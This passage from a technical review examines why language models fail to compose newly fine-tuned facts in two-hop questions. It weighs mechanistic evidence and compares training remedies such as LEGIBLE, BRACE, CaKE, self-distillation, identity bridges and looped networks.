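They used the logit lens to follow a two-hop question through the network. The question, with names in place of their symbols, is "Russ, spouse, birthplace". By layer 5, the state at "spouse" pointed clearly to Hay, Russ's spouse. From layer 6, the state at "birthplace" began to point to the answer, so layers 6 to 8 must perform the second hop.

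When the model trains on the single fact "Hay, birthplace, Showing", the lower layers find Showing by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to pass it on to the output. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed that the upper layers never learn to get from Hay to Showing when the model trains on single facts.

They tested this in three ways. The first was to predict the final hidden state from an earlier one by a linear formula:

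h⁸ ≈ W · hˡ

Here hˡ is the state at the last relation after layer l, and W is a matrix fitted to examples. For single facts, the formula was almost exact from layer 5 onwards, as expected if the upper layers only pass on an answer. For two-hop questions, it fitted clearly less well at layer 5, where the model still had part of the computation left to do.

Blocking attention gave more direct evidence. When the researchers stopped "birthplace" from attending to "Hay" in layers 6 to 8, the model could still answer most single-fact questions. But when they stopped "birthplace" from attending to "spouse" in the same layers of a two-hop question, accuracy fell almost to zero. Blocking attention in the lower layers greatly reduced accuracy on single facts but hardly affected two-hop questions.

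Finally, they trained the upper layers to do the missing lookup. They fed the single facts that had failed as second hops directly into layer 6 as hidden states, so that the upper layers had to produce "Showing" from the states for Hay and birthplace. This training contained no new two-hop questions, but accuracy on the two-hop questions the model had failed rose substantially. This is good evidence that the upper layers had been unable to do this lookup.

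The same network also gives some evidence that a model represents an entity differently as an input and as a bridge. The state for Hay at the bridge in layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero with the state for the word "Hay" after the first layer. This is weaker evidence than the intervention, because one would expect states from such different layers to differ anyway.

### Do the explanations fit together?

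The studies locate the fault in different places, partly because they tested different combinations of facts:

| Source | Proposed fault | Facts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Shi | Fine-tuning on the first fact doesn't produce a bridge state that the second hop can use | New first hop, pretrained second hop, familiar bridge |
| Dai and colleagues | Information about the new facts is in the wrong layers | Both facts new, real genes, drugs and academic entities |
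| Zhang and colleagues | The upper layers haven't learned to look up the second fact | Small model trained from scratch on symbols |

The results of Shi and of Zhang and colleagues are compatible, because one concerns how a model produces the bridge and the other how it uses it. Dai and colleagues agree with Shi that the middle layers matter, but differ on what those layers need. Dai and colleagues suggest moving information down from the late layers, but in Shi's tests on edited facts, training the middle layers to resemble the late ones did worse than plain fine-tuning. Self-patching picks the best pair of layers for each question, so it can succeed even if no single pair works well across questions.

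Together, these faults could explain why a model sometimes composes one new fact with one old fact but almost never composes two new ones. The argument below is an inference, since none of these studies tested it directly.

In the question about the release year of Nadia's favourite language, the first hop is new, so the bridge state may be poor. But during pretraining the model developed a good state for Scala, and its upper layers learned to look up facts from such states, so an imperfect bridge will sometimes be good enough. Shi's results fit this explanation. With methods that did not train the bridge to resemble the model's own reading of the entity, models answered 36% to 45% of the questions whose bridge was closer to the new entity in most of the relevant layers, and 14% to 24% of the others.

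When only the second hop is new, as with the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple, the bridge (Tokyo) comes from pretraining, and the difficulty is looking up the new fact from it. Zhang and colleagues' explanation would also explain why OLMo did better when Feng and colleagues froze its first 24 layers, because those layers could then not pass a finished answer to the later ones.

For Russ and Hay, both hops have to work after fine-tuning, but two independent faults probably don't explain the whole score of zero. Llama 3 8B composed roughly 31% of the pairs it could have in the semi-synthetic test. Suppose a new first hop works equally often for Russ, and the second hop succeeds or fails independently. A model that got more than about 1.2% of such questions right would have less than a 5% chance of missing all 243. To stay below that rate, the new second hop could work no more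 than about 4% of the time. That is possible, but it seems low given the ability Llama 3 8B showed with new second hops in the ranking tests by Feng and colleagues.

The unfamiliar bridge is a likely third cause. Shi could repair the question about gelato because the model already had a good state for Portugal. The model has no such state for Hay, because the word "Hay" had nothing to do with this person before fine-tuning. It must learn one from only two facts, one with Hay as the output and one with Hay as the input.

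The small symbolic model was trained on many more facts per entity. Each entity was the answer to about 20 facts and the subject of another 20. Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge's state in a two-hop question with a state for the same entity from a different single fact. Early in training, this swap usually led to a wrong answer. Later, the model gave the right answer after the swap more and more often, as its accuracy on new two-hop questions rose. It had evidently learned to represent an entity in the same way whichever fact led to it. Fine-tuning with only one fact leading to Hay does little to train a model to do this.

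Another possible cause is the number of facts, which was far larger in the "Spouses" runs than in the semi-synthetic ones. Wang and Sun describe a way in which new entities could interfere with one another. Suppose a and b are the hidden states for two people, and α and β are the activations in an MLP block that produce them. In simplified form, one training step changes a by

Δa = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

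where η is the step size. The last term means that learning about person b also moves the state for person a whenever the two share activations. More new people would therefore mean more interference. However, Dai and colleagues found two-hop accuracy between 8% and 18% whether they taught 100 facts or 10,000, so the number of facts alone probably doesn't explain a drop to zero.

Their models also scored above zero when both facts were new. The bridges were real entities that may have appeared in the pretraining data, so this result fits the idea that a familiar bridge helps. But the support is weak because the study gives no accuracy for guessing. A better experiment would repeat the "Spouses" design with familiar bridges. Fine-tuning could teach a model that Nadia's favourite language is Scala and, in a separate document, teach it a made-up mascot for Scala. If the model could then name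 the mascot of Nadia's favourite language, the unfamiliarity of Hay would be a large part of the problem.

### A difference of kind or of degree?

Balesni and colleagues base an argument on the reversal curse, which affects both pretrained and fine-tuned facts. That argument would be stronger if the curse and the failure to compose had the same cause.

Wang and Sun propose a cause for the reversal curse that closely resembles the hypothesis about outputs and inputs. In "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", the model represents Tom Smith in its lower layers as it processes his name, and Mary Stone in its upper layers as it predicts hers. If the model doesn't link the lower-layer and upper-layer representations of the same entity, learning Mary Stone as an answer won't help it answer a question about her. To support this explanation, they trained transformers on facts in which each entity had its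 own single vector instead of a multi-token name. These models learned to reverse facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first.

But Zhang and colleagues also gave each entity a single token, and their model still failed on unfamiliar second hops. A reversed question needs only one lookup, which the lower layers can perform as soon as the model has read the name, while a two-hop question needs another lookup in higher layers. The two failures may therefore have a common cause, but fixing one would not necessarily fix the other.

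Shi found more direct evidence in 1,302 pretrained facts about who wrote a given work, all of which Qwen 2.5 7B could state. At the end of "was written by", the logit lens ranked the author among the top ten tokens for 78% of the works. At the end of "The person who wrote" followed by the title, it did so for at most 0.1% in any layer from 8 to 26. Shi takes this to mean that the model stores even a pretrained fact as an answer to produce. The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the logit lens shows which word is likely to come next, and the author's name does not normally follow such a phrase.

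Patching again gives better evidence that a poor bridge causes some failures with pretrained facts too. When Shi replaced the bridge's state with the model's state for the author's name, accuracy on two-hop questions about authors rose from 27% to 39%. Shi also fitted a linear map from poor bridge states to good ones on half of the authors, to see whether a general correction existed. The map didn't help with the other half, so the fault seems to vary from fact to fact.

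In the clearest comparison, Shi fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on the usual paraphrases of true facts that it had already learned in pretraining. Shi then asked 203 two-hop questions, each combining two facts that the original model could give when asked about them separately. The original model got 75% right, and the fine-tuned model got 57%. The facts were the same, so the loss must come from the fine-tuning. Some of the loss was general damage, because accuracy on unrelated single facts also fell, from 75% to 69%.

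This evidence suggests that fine-tuned facts about familiar entities differ from pretrained ones in degree. The same repair helps with both, and fine-tuned facts usually have more to gain from it. For a new bridge entity such as Hay, the difference could still be one of kind, because the model may have no usable state for that entity. Shi's method can't test this as it stands, because it takes the correct bridge state from a model that already knew the entity before fine-tuning.

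## Can new facts be trained so that they compose?

Some training methods can make a new fact much easier to compose with another fact, at least when the other fact comes from pretraining. In the strongest result, Qwen 2.5 7B correctly answered 71% of two-hop questions whose first hop was a newly trained fact, compared with 30% after plain fine-tuning. The evidence for composing two new facts is thinner and more mixed. Each method is based on a hypothesis about why composition fails, so its results are also evidence about that hypothesis.

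### Adding more reasoning to the training data

A fine-tuned model may lack practice in using the new fact. In *CaKE* (2025), Yao, Fang and colleagues argue that ordinary knowledge editing changes isolated parameters without connecting the new fact to the parts of the model that carry out multi-step reasoning. Information about the fact may then fail to reach the last token of the question, or arrive too weakly to affect the answer. To fix this, they add practice tasks for each edit that require the model to reason with the new fact.

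Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues also treat updating knowledge as a reasoning problem in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026). Their model writes its own multi-step questions and answers them with the new fact in its prompt. It then learns to give the same answers without the fact in its prompt.

In *Anchoring the Bridge Across Hops* (2026), Tang, Tang and colleagues instead start from the idea that the model represents the bridge entity differently in the two facts. Their method, BRACE, takes phrases describing the bridge from one shared pool and adds them to the training sentences for both hops. For example, "Toyota" might become "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota".

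Shi compared these methods in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, using 213 questions from MQuAKE in which the new word is only the bridge and the second hop comes from pretraining:

| Training method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Self-generated questions (Gao and colleagues) | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| BRACE | 36% | 37% | 36% |
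| No editing, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |

None of the three came close to the models' accuracy with their original facts. CaKE's practice tasks mainly helped with questions whose answer is the new word itself. On RippleEdits questions that reach the new word through another subject, the tasks raised Qwen 2.5's accuracy from 76% to 96% and left Llama 3's at 80%, but there were only 25 such questions.

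BRACE's scores depend on how much the model may write. After training on the descriptions, a model puts one before every entity it names, so an answer can reach the length limit before the name appears. With the ten-token limit used for the other methods, BRACE scored 24% to 26%. Its scores in the table come from the first sentence of a longer answer.

These results suggest that a lack of practice is not the main obstacle for this kind of question. They are weaker evidence about the methods themselves, because Shi adapted BRACE to a task it wasn't designed for, used only about five self-generated questions per edit, and doesn't mention any background stories in that version of Gao and colleagues' method.

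*KELE* suggests that edits may also fail because traces of the old fact pull the model back to its old answer, so its method erases the old fact while inserting the new one. This fits errors such as answering "Rome" after an edit that moves gelato's origin from Italy to Portugal. But it can't be the whole explanation, because models also answered few two-hop questions about fictional people like Nadia, about whom they had no old facts to erase.

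### Training the bridge's hidden state

Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, is based on the finding that a fine-tuned model can state a new fact while its hidden state at the bridge remains poor. If the poor state is why the model fails to compose the new fact with others, training it to produce a better state should let it do so without training on any two-hop examples.

Suppose an edit makes the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. LEGIBLE combines four steps:

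1. The model trains on the new fact in several wordings, as in plain fine-tuning.
2. The model names the role of the answer, for instance "country of citizenship". This gives descriptions such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya".
3. Training pulls the hidden state at the end of each description towards the original model's state for "Latvia" in the sentence "This is about Latvia".
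4. For three other people, training keeps the state for their country of citizenship where it was.

The loss is

L = L_LM + w · (L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h(d) − e‖² / ‖e‖²

L_keep = average of ‖h(d′) − h₀(d′)‖² / ‖h₀(d′)‖²

L_LM is the usual loss on the text, and the extra terms have weight w = 3. In L_read, h(d) is the edited model's state for the description of Lipnitskaya's country, and e is the original model's state for Latvia. In L_keep, d′ describes another person's country, and h₀ is the original model's state. All the states come from the layer where the second hop stops using the bridge, layer 24 of 28 in Qwen 2.5.

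Shi then asked for the official language of the country where Lipnitskaya holds citizenship. Qwen 2.5 answered "Latvia" after plain fine-tuning and "Russian" after CaKE. After LEGIBLE, it answered "Latvian", even though the question described her country in words that the training descriptions didn't use.

On the 213 questions, Qwen 2.5 scored 71% with LEGIBLE, Llama 3 scored 62% and Qwen 3 scored 63%. All three composed the new facts more often than their original ones. Under the stricter scoring rule, which rejects answers that name the bridge or the old answer, Qwen 2.5 scored 50% with LEGIBLE, 15% with plain fine-tuning and 35% with its original facts.

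The method also worked on the semi-synthetic test, in which 20 fictional people are each connected to something real:

| Stage or question | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop, before fine-tuning | 8% | 9% |
| Two-hop, after plain fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Two-hop, after LEGIBLE | 49% | 41% |
| Second hop alone | 67% | 66% |

A new fact can compose better than a pretrained one. Shi's explanation is that pretrained facts also produce imperfect bridge states. One way to test this is to use LEGIBLE to retrain a model on true facts it already knows. For Qwen 2.5, this raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 75% to 89%, whereas plain fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it. The training added no new information about the world, so the improvement must come from how the model represents or uses what it already knew.

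Other experiments support the claim that the bridge state causes the gain in accuracy. When w rose from 0 to 3, accuracy on the 213 questions rose from 30% to 71%, and the distance between the bridge state and its target fell from 0.79 to 0.16. In models trained this way, replacing the new entity's state with the old entity's lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%. The choice of target also matters, since accuracy was only 25% to 32% when Shi trained the bridge to match the state the model has when the new fact is in its prompt.

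LEGIBLE still damages other facts, though less than plain fine-tuning. After an edit, Qwen 2.5 kept 66% of its correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, and Llama 3 kept 46%, compared with 42% and 26% after plain fine-tuning. With AlphaEdit, which changes only certain early-layer weights, they kept 98% and 99%. In a smaller test, protecting 30 other subjects instead of three increased the share that Qwen 2.5 kept from 64% to 80%.

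### Making the middle layers resemble later ones

Dai and colleagues believe that information about new facts sits in the wrong layers, so they try to bring it into the middle layers during training. Their method is called layer-wise representation self-distillation. In self-distillation, one part of a model serves as the teacher for another part of the same model. For a question about which gene is active in the embryo, the loss is

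L = L_answer + λ · ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

L_answer is the usual loss on the answer, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. h_mid and h_late are the states for the word "embryo" halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers. The researchers treat h_late as fixed when they compute the correction, so the extra term changes only the layers up to the middle one.

Dai and colleagues taught four models 1,000 facts each. Both facts behind every two-hop question were new:

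| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

The method improved accuracy in all 12 comparisons between runs with the same random seed, and recall of the single facts stayed at about 98%. The position of the loss matters, since applying the same loss to the words just before the entity had no effect.

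The direction of the pull seems to matter less. In preliminary runs with Qwen 2.5 3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 15.9%, compared with 10.2% for plain fine-tuning. If the benefit came from moving information down from later layers, pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 should have helped less. Making the layers more alike may be enough, perhaps because later layers can then use the same representation as earlier ones.

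The method did much worse in Shi's comparison. It scored 23% on the 213 questions with Qwen 2.5, 11% with Llama 3 and 25% with Qwen 3, all below plain fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the method damages older knowledge. After a single edit, Llama 3 could still correctly answer only 7% of the questions about unrelated facts that it had answered correctly before. The second hop in Shi's questions is a fact learned in pretraining, so losing older facts directly lowers the score. Dai and colleagues trained their models on both facts, so this damage could go unnoticed in their own test.

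### Teaching the model that Hay is Hay

Researchers who train small models from scratch can test remedies that are harder to isolate in a pretrained model. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, argue that ordinary two-hop data never requires a model to treat Hay the answer and Hay the subject as the same entity. For each bridge entity, they add one training example, called an identity bridge, in which the input and the correct output are the same, such as "Hay" and "Hay". The training data in their main experiments contains no two-hop questions.

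They prove that it works in a simplified model, where each input word adds a fixed set of scores to the possible answers:

scores(Russ, spouse, birthplace) = W(Russ) + W(spouse) + W(birthplace)

W(Russ) is the row of a matrix W that belongs to Russ. The relation words mainly select the kind of answer, here a city, and Russ's row has to select the right one. Theory shows that gradient descent, the usual method of training, drives this model towards the solution of

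minimise ½‖W‖∗²  subject to  score(right answer) − score(any other answer) ≥ 1

The condition applies to every training example. ‖W‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of W's singular values, and it tends to be smaller when the rows of W share a pattern.

A small example, much simpler than the proof, shows why sharing matters. Take only the rows for Russ and Hay:

| Input | Score for Hay | Score for Showing |
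|---|---|---|
| Russ | 1 | y |
| Hay | 1 | 1 |

Suppose training fixes three scores at 1: Russ's score for Hay (from the marriage), Hay's score for Showing (from the birthplace), and Hay's score for Hay (from the identity bridge). Russ's score for Showing, y, is free. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if y is 0 and 2 if y is 1. Training favours the smaller norm, so it favours a link from Russ to Showing. Without the identity bridge, Hay's score for Hay is also free. The norm is then 2 whether both free scores are 0 or both are 1, so training doesn't favour the link.

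Lin and colleagues prove that the full simplified model, with many entities and one relation per hop, answers every two-hop question correctly with the identity bridge and none correctly without it. But the model finds the answers through a shortcut, by linking Russ directly with Showing. Such a direct association can form even if no training document contains both names, so the absence of a shared document is not enough to show that a model used the bridge entity.

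Full transformers gave a similar result. With one first-hop relation, small networks built like Llama, Qwen 3 and Gemma answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose to nine. One would expect this from a shortcut, since Russ is then linked to several answers and the model has to use the relation to choose among them. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the share left intact, so the benefit did not spread to other bridge entities.

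Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large ones more strongly, restored much of the lost accuracy. It also brought the hidden state for "Russ, spouse" closer to the state for "Hay", which suggests that the network was relying more on the bridge.

Lin and colleagues argue that pretrained models already have something like an identity bridge because they can repeat a word. They fine-tuned them on real single facts, then tested them with prompts that left out the first relation, such as one saying that a novel "was born in the city of". When a model had answered the full question correctly, the right city also tended to become more probable after the shortened prompt. They interpret this as a direct association between the novel and the city, but the model might also have inferred that the prompt meant the novel's author.

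Their argument raises a problem for the identity bridge as a remedy. Llama 3 8B can presumably repeat the word "Hay", but it answered none of the "Spouses" questions when it learned the facts from separate documents. So being able to copy a bridge entity's name is not enough to make facts about it compose.

### Using the same layers for both hops

Zhang and colleagues changed the network instead of the data. They had found that the upper layers of their small transformer never learned to look up facts that appeared in training only in isolation. In a looped version, the top four layers have the same weights as the bottom four, so the network runs through one set of layers twice. A fact the model learns for direct questions is then also available for the second hop.

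In the looped network, the researchers again trained on two-hop examples built from familiar facts and tested the other combinations:

| First hop | Second hop | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | about 100% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | over 80% | 97% |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | near zero | 97% |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | near zero | 84% |

A looped network with a Llama-style design was trained on natural-language questions built from real facts. It scored 74% on questions with a familiar first hop and an unfamiliar second hop, and 62% when both hops were unfamiliar.

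This strongly supports the idea that a fact must be available in the layers that perform the second hop. The hidden states also changed as expected. The cosine similarity between the bridge's state in layer 5 and the state for the bridge's name in layer 1 rose from about zero to 0.81, now that the network had to process both with the same weights.

The remedy is hard to apply to an existing model because its layers have already learned to do different things. Biran and colleagues gave pretrained models something like a second pass, but they had to search for a pair of layers that worked for each question. Zhang and colleagues also trained their networks on many two-hop examples about familiar facts, so their results don't show that a loop alone would be enough.

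### What has been tested with two new facts?

LEGIBLE has not passed this test. It correctly answered 85% to 89% of the MQuAKE cases that edit both hops, but the answer in those cases is a word that the edit has just trained the model to produce. Plain fine-tuning does about as well on questions that end in the new word. The questions about Nadia test composition more fairly, but their second hop comes from pretraining.

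Applying LEGIBLE to Russ and Hay would raise a further difficulty, because the original model has no state for this Hay to use as the target. One could first teach the model where Hay was born and then use its new state for Hay. Even then, the upper layers would have to look up a new fact from that state. *ACE* reports that editing methods do particularly badly when the edited fact is about an unnamed intermediate entity, such as Hay.

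Several other methods for pretrained models have been applied to pairs of new facts:

- **Lens losses:** Balesni and colleagues found no improvement on the "Spouses" questions.
- **Self-distillation:** Dai and colleagues found modest gains, with a best score of 18.7%. The bridges were real biomedical entities, such as genes and proteins, and the study gives no accuracy for guessing.
- **BRACE:** Tang and colleagues designed it to teach two counterfactual facts together. Shi's comparison taught only one of the two, so its scores don't show how well BRACE does the job it was made for.
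- **Referencing texts:** With the passages by Zhang, Li and Wu that leave the reader to work out each fact, Llama 3 8B reached 92.5%.

The last result is by far the best, and its bridge entities were invented cities, so an unfamiliar bridge doesn't make composition impossible. But the experiment covered only 20 countries, and the model already did well above chance when it learned the same facts from plain statements. Rewriting the documents about Russ and Hay in the same way would test whether the method works where composition failed completely.

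Scale is another open question. Shi tested LEGIBLE on models of up to 14 billion parameters. At that size it still had an advantage, scoring 78%, compared with 38% for plain fine-tuning and 61% for the original facts. But most of the tests taught one fact at a time. When Shi retrained Qwen 2.5 on 213 facts that it already knew, accuracy on two-hop questions reached 89% with a separate copy of the model for each fact but only 81% when one copy learned them all. A useful update might involve many thousands of facts, and the combined damage to other knowledge could be much greater. Shi also both designed LEGIBLE and compared it with its rivals, so other researchers still need to replicate the results.
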